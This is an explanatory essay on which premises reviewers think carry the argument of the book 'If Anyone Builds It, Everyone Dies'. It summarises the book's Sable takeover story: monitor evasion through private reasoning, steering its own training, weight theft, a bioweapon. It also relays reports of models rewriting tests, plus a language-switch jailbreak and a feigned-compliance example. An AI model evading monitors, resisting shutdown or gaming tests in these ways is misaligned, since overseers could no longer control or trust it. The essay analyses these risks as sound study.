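# Which premises carry the argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", according to its reviewers

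## The book's argument, and what it means for a premise to be load-bearing

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of building artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings. Its subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* in the American edition and *The Case Against Superintelligent AI* in the British one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. The book came out on 16 September 2025, as MIRI announced in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025). In a newsletter that July, MIRI presented the book as its main effort to warn policymakers and the general public.

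Yudkowsky has warned about superhuman AI for many years, but he also unintentionally helped the industry. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first major backer, and the investment that followed helped start the race he had been warning against. Soares has worked in the field for over a decade, after jobs at Microsoft and Google, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The book is short and non-technical, unlike Yudkowsky's earlier writing, which includes a long list from 2022 of separate reasons to expect failure.

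### The thesis

The "it" in the title is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Yudkowsky and Soares define as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They avoid the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because people disagree so much about its meaning. They do not fear chatbots or the other AI systems now on sale.

The book's thesis has a condition that the title leaves out. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes it in full: if anyone anywhere builds an ASI "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This is the caveated thesis. The title alone states the uncaveated thesis, which is a stronger claim. Someone who thinks a wiser civilisation could build a safe ASI in 2100 could still accept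 the caveated thesis.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly that view. Adler points out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they do not believe alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what its developers, or humanity, intend, is impossible. They think people could solve it with enough trial and error, as people solved flight. They would even like humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, though under conditions that do not hold today.

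### The three parts

The first part of the book explains why ASI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that ASI will arrive, though they do not predict when. Companies are openly trying to build it and stand to profit if they succeed. Nothing in physics limits the best thinking to biological brains. AI could also take over AI research, with each system helping to produce a better one. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM" in the field's slang.

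Two related terms are easy to confuse with it. In a fast takeoff, AI goes quickly from below human level to far above it. A discontinuity is a jump in capability so large that lessons from earlier systems no longer apply. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, just as a car can accelerate quickly and still pass through every speed on the way.

The danger begins with how engineers make these systems. They "grow" a modern AI rather than craft it. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Engineers can inspect every weight and still have little idea how the system will behave. Kraus relays the book's comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot tell its character from its DNA.

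Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training for success also produces something like wanting, in a behavioural sense. A chess engine defends its queen and sets traps, so one can usefully describe it as wanting to win, whether or not it feels anything. Companies are already trying to build agents that pursue goals on their own, because such agents would be useful. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with alien drives, goals that arise as a side effect and differ from what the trainers aimed at, much as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream.

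An ASI with such drives would see little use in keeping humans around, and the authors say humans would lose a conflict with it. Kraus repeats their comparison to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. An ASI could devise strategies and technologies that no human anticipates. It could also think perhaps thousands of times faster than a person, hold far more in memory and copy itself in minutes.

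The second part is a three-chapter story about an AI named Sable. In the near future, a company has a new technique that makes Sable smarter the more chips it runs on at once. Reviewers disagree about whether this technique amounts to a sudden jump. The company sets Sable to work overnight on hard mathematics problems, using all its chips, while a smaller AI watches for forbidden lines of thought. During the night, Sable drifts into a way of reasoning that the monitors cannot follow and uses it to plan its escape. It shapes its work so that the next round of training will carry its aims into the version that customers use.

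Once that version is on the market, copies of Sable find one another and begin to cooperate. They steal the weights and set up an unmonitored copy on computing power bought with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable gathers money, human helpers and access to biological laboratories, and it quietly hampers rival AI projects. It does not kill everyone yet, because it still needs people to keep the power stations and data centres running. It also does not make itself much more intelligent, because it has an alignment problem of its own and cannot be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals.

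So it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and later causes cancer. Governments and companies give Sable enormous computing resources to search for cures, and they use AI across the economy to replace workers who are sick or dead. The virus keeps mutating, so they depend on AI for years. Eventually Sable solves its own alignment problem, and only then does it become fully superintelligent. Humanity does not survive what follows, which Kraus lists as microscopic self-replicating factories, power plants and solar panels over the whole Earth, and probes sent into space.

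Yudkowsky and Soares offer this story as one of many they could have written. The Argument's reviewer stresses in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that they take pains to say so. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as adding that they could equally have written about thousands of superhuman AIs biding their time, with the same ending.

The third part covers what people should do. Its chapter "A Cursed Problem" explains why the authors think alignment is so hard by comparing it with three kinds of engineering where mistakes can be disastrous. Some of a space probe's defects appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run away faster than its operators can react. A computer's defences must hold against an intelligent attacker, and with ASI the attacker may be the system being guarded. These comparisons lead to the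 one-shot claim that developers must align the first AI able to take over the world without having learned from a failure at that level, because such a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

They propose a worldwide halt through an international treaty that would place most high-performance AI chips under monitoring and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Collier notes in *More Was Possible* that without international monitoring, nobody could legally own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024. Leading companies train their models on tens of thousands. Harms answers that eight such chips already cost more than $200,000, so few private individuals would notice the limit. He also cites the book's online supplement, in which the authors propose to let existing chatbots keep running and to make exceptions for supervised medical AI.

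### Wildeford's eight steps

Several reviewers summarized the argument as a list. The most useful list is by Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who also writes about AI policy, and Harms quotes it in full. Paraphrased, it runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and sooner or later somebody will build it. Chess and Go programs did not stop at the level of the best human players, and machines have advantages in speed and memory that brains lack.
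2. AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give one a chosen set of values. Training yields systems whose inner workings their makers do not understand.
3. Training an AI to act nicely does not settle what it wants. General competence brings goals of its own as a by-product, and greater intelligence does not pull those goals towards human ones.
4. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Whatever it is after, it will do better if it stays switched on, has resources and faces no threats. Humans compete for the resources and might switch it off, so it removes them, without malice.
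5. Humanity has one chance to get the values right, since the first failure would be catastrophic.
6. Superintelligence therefore leads to human extinction with near certainty, however good its builders' intentions.
7. The only rational response is an immediate and verifiable halt to large-scale AI development across the world.
8. Governments that will not go that far should at least prepare the means to halt later. Yudkowsky and Soares think this inadequate but worth doing.

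Steps 1 to 5 are premises, step 6 is the conclusion, and steps 7 and 8 are advice that follows if step 6 is true. Wildeford derives step 6 from steps 2 to 5 "and maybe other reasons". An important one is the claim that an ASI would win a fight with humanity, which is not a separate step in the list. This claim connects step 4, in which an ASI has a motive to remove humans, to step 6, in which humans are dead. The book defends it at length, and some reviewers single it out.

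Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models, reduces the argument to three premises: superintelligence will inevitably come, it will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans, and nothing except not building it can stop that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rewrites this version in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In his wording, superintelligence could come soon. If it comes from anything like current techniques, it will pursue some goal in ways unlikely to leave humans alive, and once it exists, it will be too late to correct a mistake. The structure is much the same, but Mowshowitz replaces "inevitably" with "could" and "unlikely", so an objection to Marcus's version may not apply to his.

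### The removal test

A premise is load-bearing if, without it, the conclusion fails or no longer holds at the strength its author claimed. The test is to suppose the premise false, keep everything else, and see whether the conclusion still follows. Collier applies the term to the intelligence explosion, which she thinks the whole book rests on. Harms replies by using this test, asking which of Wildeford's steps would fail without an intelligence explosion.

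Whether a premise is load-bearing depends on which conclusion it is meant to support. If a global halt turned out to be unenforceable, that would undermine step 7 but not step 6, because the danger of a machine does not depend on whether governments can agree to ban it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judges the book's parts separately in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He recommends the first two parts to a general audience, advises readers to skip the third, and remains unpersuaded of the book's thesis.

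A load-bearing premise is also different from a crux. A crux is a point two people disagree on that would change at least one person's conclusion if it were settled. The premise that superintelligence is possible is load-bearing because the book's argument fails without it, but it isn't a crux between two people who both accept it.

Most of the confusion about which premises are load-bearing comes from how strong the conclusion is. The claim that someone could steal a bicycle left unlocked outside a railway station requires only that a thief might pass and that the bicycle can be wheeled away. The claim that it will almost certainly be gone by evening also requires that thieves pass often and that no attendant is watching. If an attendant occasionally checks the racks, theft is no longer almost certain but is still possible, so the attendant's absence is load-bearing only for the stronger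 claim.

The two claims can lie far apart, as a little arithmetic shows. An argument is conjunctive when it needs every one of its premises. If it needs four independent premises, being 95 percent sure of the conclusion requires being almost 99 percent sure of each premise, whereas a one-in-ten chance of the conclusion requires only about 56 percent for each. An argument is disjunctive when any one of several premises is enough. If there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 50 percent chance, disaster is about 94 percent likely. Doubt about a single premise therefore weakens a confident conjunctive argument far more than a disjunctive one.

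Yudkowsky and Soares make the confident claim. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Their defenders sometimes defend the weaker claim instead. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill, the case for alarm is that nobody can be more than 90 percent confident in all the assumptions that would make a race to superintelligence safe, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The response there is that this is a different thesis from the book's, and was never the one being criticized.

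### The reviewers

Most of the critics who looked for the load-bearing premise are themselves worried about AI, though to different degrees. Harms's views are closest to the book's. He is an alignment researcher at MIRI and a novelist, and he thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves slowly. Mowshowitz, who publishes long weekly surveys of AI news, is nearly as alarmed. In his *Book Review*, he accepts the caveated thesis if "probably" is added before "dies". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with about nine tenths of the book. He disputes some of the reasoning but thinks more than one line of argument leads to the book's conclusions.

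Shlegeris sees a substantial risk of takeover, including from AIs that are not wildly superintelligent, but he expects the world to change in important ways before ASI arrives. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks people underrate the danger of having only one try. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, recommends the book but sees significant holes in its central argument. His own main fear is that even an obedient ASI would be destabilising at best and fatal at worst. MacAskill also expects humanity to mishandle the future even if alignment goes well. Wildeford is very optimistic about what people can do with superintelligence, but he also says that anyone who is not at least slightly a "doomer" doesn't understand the situation.

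Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, knows the debates within AI safety well and defends the work of the field's more mainstream organisations against the authors' pessimism. Much of her criticism concerns the quality of their case, which she finds less coherent than their earlier writing. Kraus, a journalist on a Tarbell fellowship who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, thinks the thesis is unproven but says even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Marcus thinks the danger of AI going rogue is real and that governments are too relaxed about it, but he is far less worried than the authors. A blogger who writes as Nostream puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, which Nostream also considers unacceptable.

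## The view that the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability

Collier's main objection in *Asterisk* is that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a fast takeoff without arguing for it. The book's introduction has two sentences on the idea. Collier disputes that extinction is nearly certain, and she thinks nobody could be so sure of it without expecting a fast takeoff.

Collier's reasoning concerns the claim that developers get only one shot. People rarely solve a hard technical problem if they cannot learn from their mistakes. But AI developers make mistakes all the time with current systems, and they can learn from those mistakes unless today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing about it. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, each system resembles the one before it and old lessons still apply. She concludes that developers would then have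 more than one shot.

Collier also thinks the evidence so far points to gradual progress. AI has improved quickly, but along fairly predictable scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and Collier observes that it has spent plenty of time there. In her view, the best reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps improving, so it is awkward for the authors to rely on that progress while holding that nothing can be learned from the systems that show it.

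Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, raises a related objection to the story of Sable. He recommends the book to general readers, as Collier notes, though he is much less certain of its main premise. He objects to "parallel scaling", the book's name for the technique that makes Sable smarter on more chips. He doesn't find the technique especially implausible, but he calls it an extra assumption that nobody has justified and that changes the whole story. Without it, many competing AIs would slowly improve over several years, as more moderate worriers expect, instead of a single AI turning from safe to dangerous at one particular moment, as MIRI expects.

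Alexander then argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think something like parallel scaling is likely, it is the crux of their disagreement with everyone else in the field, and they should have spent more time defending it. If they don't think it is likely, he finds it hard to see why they included it, except to tilt the story in their favor.

Alexander prefers how *AI 2027* handles the same events. In that version, an AI gradually becomes misaligned while its developers test it, the company releases it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy because doing so makes money. In the book, Sable has to smuggle itself into a consumer product within hours and then steal cryptocurrency, and each twist gives the reader another chance to stop believing. Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares find the slower story too moderate because it gives companies time to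 catch a dangerous AI early. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he writes that they seem to imagine an AI that "goes from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". He has argued with them about this and still doesn't understand why they believe it. The best explanation he can offer readers is Soares's essay on the "sharp left turn".

### Four different claims

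Collier and Alexander object to slightly different things, and the debate that followed conflated four claims. The intelligence explosion claim is that AI improves because AI is doing the research. Fast takeoff concerns how long the improvement takes, and discontinuity concerns whether earlier systems prepare anyone for later ones. The fourth claim is that a single dominant AI will get so far ahead that no other AI can hold it in check.

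Each of these can happen without the others. Harms points out that *AI 2027* extrapolated fairly predictable trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone, so an explosion need not involve a discontinuity. MacAskill, whom a commenter quotes in the same discussion, thinks AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, but he considers sudden, large leaps unlikely. He pictures a fast takeoff in which each generation of AI helps people align the next.

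Human researchers could also cause a sudden jump without help from AI. Another commenter imagines that companies build an enormous data centre, their language models stall, and a few years later someone works out the learning algorithm of the human neocortex. Running that algorithm on all the existing hardware would then produce the jump. Someone replying in the thread doubts that it would be so sudden, because developers need time to scale up any new method.

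An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to end with a single dominant AI. Harms thinks several systems could take off side by side, which is the premise of his 2016 novel, *Crystal Society*. He believes Yudkowsky's default guess is that the first AI to take off would seize everything, but the authors say in the book's online supplement that the number of AIs is a hard call.

The table shows which claim each critic thinks the book needs.

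| Claim | Who thinks the book needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion | Collier, in an early version of her review |
| Fast takeoff | Collier, in the review as it now stands |
| Discontinuity | Collier, in her comments on Harms's reply; Alexander, for the Sable story |
| Single dominant AI | Collier, for the treaty on chips; Alexander, for the Sable story |

### Harms's test, and Collier's revision

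Yudkowsky responded to an early version of Collier's review by saying that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier reports this in the current version and says she disagrees. Harms defends Yudkowsky's position at greater length.

Harms responds to a slightly different version of Collier's text from the one on *Asterisk*'s website today. In the version quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier wrote about the intelligence explosion rather than fast takeoff, and called it "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms disputes the word "everything". He goes through Wildeford's steps and finds that the first four hold without FOOM: superintelligence is still possible, AI minds are still alien, training for niceness still doesn't determine what an AI wants, and power is still useful for almost any goal.

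He hesitates only over the second step. If progress were slow, people might learn how to give an AI the values they choose before any AI became dangerous, and their present ignorance would matter less. He still thinks the minds would be alien and opaque. He guesses that Collier thinks the fifth step, the one-shot claim, requires FOOM. He rejects that too, because beating a weak AI doesn't give people experience with one strong enough to win.

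Harms also cites Sable, which barely improves itself until humanity has lost power. He says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion. Harms adds that the story could do without parallel scaling, which he compares to earlier breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Harms is right that the argument doesn't depend on FOOM. Without an intelligence explosion, most of Wildeford's list is unaffected, and so is Sable's takeover. But Harms's test doesn't answer Alexander, who objected to a different kind of jump. Sable improves itself very little that night because its makers have already improved it.

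The video channel AI in Context has since retold the story with a Sable that is more like a scaled-up version of current language models, as it explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling. This Sable reasons in tokens, which are fragments of text, and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. The channel concludes that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily require a major breakthrough in design. The retelling supports Harms's claim that parallel scaling is optional, at least for telling the story, but it doesn't show how likely a company would be to miss the warning signs if the same events unfolded over three years instead of one night.

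Clara Collier, replying to Harms in the comments, agreed that her wording had been inaccurate. She had drafted finer distinctions between FOOM, fast takeoff and discontinuity, but settled on the most extreme wording. She still holds that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first artificial general intelligence and the systems before it. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly believe they have told a story without one.

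She also clarified that she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She thinks there is a good argument that gradual progress might save us, but doesn't claim that it will. With help from Shlegeris's review, she argued that AI will keep changing the world until somebody builds ASI, so the people who have to align it will not be working in today's conditions. She wrote that the case for doom may be plausible without a discontinuity, but that she cannot see how it could be certain.

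Harms liked that last line and agreed that the book fails to show that ASI would certainly kill everyone. He would be surprised if a reader who didn't already share Yudkowsky's level of confidence finished the book with it. He also rejected the easy reply that the book only covers ASI built with today's alignment techniques. He wrote that what matters is how good alignment techniques will be when ASI arrives, which is hard to know in advance.

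Not everyone on his side went so far. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were making a fairly obvious call that surprising new information could overturn, and had never claimed conclusive proof. Another considered it only a "medium call" that the science of making AI capable will advance faster than the science of aligning it. But Collier and Harms, who at first disagreed about what the book's argument depends on, came close to agreeing about how much it proves.

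### Are Sable's abilities new, or only stronger?

Much of the thread is about Sable, because both sides treat its story as a guide to what the authors assume. Collier reads it as the story of an AI that wakes up overnight. The company, Galvanic, sets Sable to think for sixteen hours, and the authors write that "a new sort of mind begins to think". In her summary, Sable realises for the first time that it wants new skills and can change its own weights to get them. It also finds a workable plan for escaping the data centre and develops a private form of reasoning, and all of this depends on parallel scaling.

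One defender answered that Sable has no new kind of ability, only far more computing power to do what it always did, which is to keep generating approaches to a problem until one works. This commenter saw the same tendency in real systems. Some versions of Anthropic's Claude had rewritten tests to cheat at coding tasks, and OpenAI's o3 had altered an evaluation that was accidentally impossible to solve.

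A second defender went through Collier's summary line by line:

- On wanting new skills, the defender quoted the book against her. Yudkowsky and Soares write that models as far back as 2024 had thoughts about how to avoid retraining.
- On the escape plan, some AI has to be the first to find a plan that works, however smooth the progress that leads up to it.
- On the private reasoning, Galvanic's engineers built it in. Sable thinks mostly in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that stand in for words.
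- On the breakthrough, there are several advances in the story, not one. Besides parallel scaling and neuralese, Sable has a long-term memory, which AI in Context also lists.

The same defender argued that real models make jumps of this size. The defender said GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in that it uses outside tools and was trained on problems with checkable answers and on a large amount of text that another AI wrote. The defender still expected reality to be a little smoother than the story.

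A third commenter thought Collier was wrong about neuralese but that a corrected version of her point would work just as well. Partway through the night, Sable begins thinking in new concepts, which differ from its old ones much as scientific language differs from folk theory. The change makes Sable more capable and also defeats the monitors, so a jump in capability does break the oversight. The commenter suggested two ways to repair the story. Sable's reasoning might become scrambled without improving, or Galvanic might loosen its safeguards as a test and leave them loose because Sable behaved well. The commenter added that the shift could be quite small, such as a model learning sarcasm that its overseer doesn't recognise.

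Collier argued that a chatbot that suggests ways to improve itself when a user asks is very different from one that edits itself during training, unprompted, to become a better reasoner. She doubted in September 2025 that any existing AI could do the latter, and she noted that no earlier AI in the book does it. A critic who responded to her review line by line agreed that Sable's success at steering its own training is new in the story and "in some sense discontinuous" with what came before. Sable's other new abilities seem to differ from those of earlier AIs in degree.

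Her main question was why lessons from existing models would not help to contain Sable if it is only a stronger version of them. Her critic answered with the book's examples of safeguards that failed to carry over. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The critic said that after so many surprises of this kind, it would be odd to expect the next safeguard to hold.

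Collier found this argument better than the one she had read in the book. As she understood Yudkowsky and Soares, they hold that an AI's "deep" capabilities must eventually beat its makers' "shallow" tricks. She objected that this conclusion follows from the choice of adjectives, not from a finding about the world. She asked what a deep safeguard would look like and how anyone would recognise one. Her critic didn't supply a test, but agreed that the book posits some level of intelligence at which safeguards fail, and thought the case for such a level was strong.

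The Portuguese example supports both of them. The safeguard failed in a setting its designers had overlooked, but users could report the failure and the company was still around to fix it. Extending the example to Sable requires a reason why the failure that matters will not show up in advance.

### The sharp left turn

Soares offered such a reason in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*, the essay Alexander sends his readers to. Soares predicts that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, where generalizing means continuing to work in situations unlike those in training. He thinks both will seem to generalize for a while, and then only the capabilities will.

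His argument starts with a team whose AI becomes skilled far beyond the tasks it was trained on. It masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. It doesn't need special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

Soares argues that skill can spread from one task to another because almost every task rewards accurate and useful thinking. An AI that learns to play games and an AI that learns to write software pick up many of the same habits of thought. Those habits fit together like the rules of arithmetic, which let someone who has learned to add apples also add coins. Soares compares them to a well that a system slides into once it has learned enough.

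There is no such well for goals. Clear thinking helps with any goal, so becoming a clearer thinker does not move an AI towards the goals its makers had in mind. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection for passing on genes gave apes hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genes, they didn't make spreading them their goal. They still had the same desires, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

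Greater intelligence then undoes the safety training. An AI that understands its situation can see that staying switched on would help it achieve its goals, and its trained habit of accepting shutdown now interferes with that. Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its engineers train AIs in video games to let certain characters remove them from play and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. The AIs also learn to answer moral questions well, and the engineers decide that alignment was easy. Then one AI takes the sharp left turn. It keeps what it learned about judging situations accurately, but it starts to resist shutdown and deceives its operators when that is useful.

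Of the four claims, only this one involves a discontinuity. Soares adds in a note that he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, which he sees as only one way the turn could happen. Humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains. So an author can give up FOOM entirely, as Harms does on the book's behalf, and still expect the kind of jump that Collier and Alexander object to.

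Soares considers the objection that a government or a large company would already have a slightly weaker AI, which would stop any other AI from taking control of the future. As evidence for a sudden jump, he cites the one case he thinks anyone can examine, the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, when the records for airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity among animals rose sharply. His critics reply that natural selection didn't optimize very intelligently, that humans may not have risen so sharply above the evolutionary trend, or that humans won simply by inventing culture, and nothing within the culture they already have could beat them. Soares doesn't answer these replies in the essay, which he says summarizes his position rather than arguing for it.

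Soares also admits that the prediction is hard to test. He expects AIs to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, creating false confidence, so good results would not reassure him. A proper theory of intelligence might change his mind, as might AIs that passed certain levels of capability without a turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. In a follow-up, he went through other people's research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects the problem.

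Other researchers have argued the reverse, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents both arguments and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it. The review reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

In the book's second chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will have strange values because engineers grow them instead of crafting them. Collier recalls in her review that Yudkowsky also expected strange values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. As she remembers it, he argued then that an AI's values would shift suddenly during takeoff, and she cites Soares as still believing this in 2022. If the shift is the real danger, she says, it matters little how anyone built the earlier systems. Harms remembers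 the old argument differently. To his knowledge, Yudkowsky never thought that programmers could write the right values by hand. On his version, the AI would have the wrong values even without a jump in capability, though a jump could make things worse.

### Smooth progress with sudden effects

Yudkowsky has also argued that smooth progress can produce sudden danger. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed "Takeoff Speeds", an essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a gradual transition, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI, and that the world would already look very different by the time the latter arrived.

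Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker predecessor always exists. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But he denied that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology must have close to 95 percent of the effects. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the machinery of a human brain, though they have had far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet.

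His most relevant example compares two AIs. The first could conceal 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would probably get caught if it attacked, so it cooperates. The second is very sure it could conceal everything, so it attacks. The two might be two hours apart in development and almost equal in ability, but developers who had studied the weaker one would have seen nothing alarming.

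This is the best answer to Collier's revised claim, because it requires a sudden change in what the AI stands to gain from rebelling, not in how capable it is. The answer assumes that the weaker AI understands its position well enough to wait, and that nobody finds a way to detect that its good behaviour is feigned. Harms makes a milder version of the same point. He says that AIs with no hope of taking over might not think about it, since such thoughts would be useless to them, and that he can't tell whether the first dangerous AI will resemble its predecessors.

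Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that natural selection was not selecting for the ability to build reactors, so that ability could jump as a by-product of something else. Companies do select AI for usefulness, he argued, so its usefulness should increase more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, though he allowed that current training methods are a little closer to producing gradual progress than evolution was.

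A gradualist commenter on Harms's post made a more basic objection. Yudkowsky's example has one AI weighing one decision, but the commenter expects waves of AI systems to take on more and more of the world's work, with no single system whose release decides everything. The commenter compared this to genetic engineering: if parents could have ever smarter children, the enhanced people would come to run companies and governments over the generations, and no one would build "the superhuman" on any particular day. The commenter thinks developers could likewise release imperfect AIs, watch them fail and correct the next ones. Another participant attributes this gradual picture to Matthew Barnett.

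The reply was that people can lose control long before any AI seizes it. A few years ago, little of the stock market's value depended on AI. By September 2025, participants in the same thread were citing the market's dependence on AI as a reason a ban would be too expensive. If each year of gradual progress makes stopping more expensive, a civilisation could pass the point of no return without a sudden jump in capability and without noticing.

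### What a jump is needed for

The case that ASI is dangerous does not depend on a sudden jump in capability. Several critics who doubt there will be one, including Collier and Shlegeris, still think the danger is serious. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denies thinking that everything will be fine as long as AI stays on its current trendlines. *AI 2027* describes a route to extinction along such trendlines, and the hiding example requires only a small increase in ability.

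Near-certainty is harder to justify. Suppose that gradual progress gave researchers a one-in-five chance of learning what they need in time. Extinction could then be at most 80 percent likely, far below Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent. To support a figure that high, he and Soares have to show that the researchers' chance is close to zero. A sharp left turn would remove most of that chance, because what researchers had learned from earlier systems would stop applying just when they needed it. But the evidence for such a turn is thin, mostly a single analogy with human evolution, and the book contains no real defence of it. Collier's revised objection therefore succeeds against the near-certain conclusion.

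The near-certain conclusion doesn't have to rest on a jump. Researchers could have ten years of steady progress and still fail, because the problem is too hard or because the companies are careless. Harms thinks Yudkowsky would say this. In another argument, which a commenter quotes under Harms's post, Shlegeris complained that his opponents keep switching between claiming that something is true and claiming that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. If there is no jump, the authors need to defend the second claim, and they begin to do so in a passage of the Sable story that a commenter quotes in reply to Collier. They imagine that Galvanic has better monitoring, notices that something is wrong and stops the run, but another company with weaker safeguards then pushes ahead.

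## The view that the argument depends on training giving AI alien drives

A superintelligence that nobody could stop would still be harmless if it had no aims, or if its aims were the ones its makers chose, so the argument needs a premise about what a superintelligence will aim for. Some reviewers think the whole book depends on this premise. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize calls it the book's central thesis. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it the "central crux" and thinks it needed far more justification than it got.

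The premise combines two claims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their third chapter that training an AI to succeed makes it want things, and in their fourth that what it wants will differ, in ways nobody can predict, from what its trainers aimed at. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. An AI without wants cannot have alien ones, but an AI could want things strongly and still want what its makers hoped it would.

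### Does training for success produce wanting?

The authors' model of a machine that wants something is the chess program Stockfish, which plays as though it wants to win. Kraus quotes their general rule that if a mind "is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want". Under the definition behind this rule, given in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change.

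Their argument for the rule uses a self-driving taxi. Suppose engineers teach its navigation program one fixed route from city hall to the airport, which goes south, then west on the highway, then north. The program will work only in that city. If the engineers instead reward it for reaching the airport in any city, training will favour a program that builds a map and plots its own course. That program will also get around unexpected road closures, so it behaves as though it wants to reach the airport.

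*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, applies the same reasoning to animals. A thermostat has one response to one measurement. A Sphex wasp can handle many more situations, but some get stuck repeating the same routine when an experimenter keeps moving their prey. Animals that learn from experience look more as though they want things. They also get stuck less often, which the authors think is why evolution keeps producing them.

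*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* also gives an example from a real AI. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on an exercise in which a program has to break into a server and retrieve a secret text. The server was down by mistake, so o1 found a way to start it and get the text from it. The paper stresses that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack, and concludes that driven behaviour comes with general skill.

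Soares had made a version of this argument in 2023, when sceptics were pointing out that language models seemed to have few desires. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he replied that the same models were bad at long tasks, such as a large engineering project or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought that having few desires and being bad at long tasks were nearly the same fact. If so, early chatbots' apparent lack of desire was never reassuring, because companies were always going to want AI that could finish long tasks.

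The *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes argues that the chapter on wanting never establishes its claim. The reviewer says the book's argument needs all its premises to hold, and thinks this one fails. Yudkowsky and Soares give it about 2,500 words, far less than they give to the story of Sable. The reviewer agrees that the navigation program in their example would find new routes, but says it would do so for the same reason that a chess program defends its queen: its design produces those outputs from those inputs. In the reviewer's view, nothing in the example shows that the program has lasting goals that it would protect from change, or that it would mind being switched off. An AI without such goals would have nothing to misalign and no reason to see people as obstacles.

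*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes a similar objection. The blogger has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI set on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Part of the Changing Lanes objection rests on a misreading. The reviewer thinks the authors contrast a chess program, which merely computes, with a navigation program, which truly wants. But the authors say that the chess program Stockfish wants to win too. They use "want" to describe a pattern of behaviour, which can be dangerous even if only computation produces it, as with a guided missile that has no feelings about its target.

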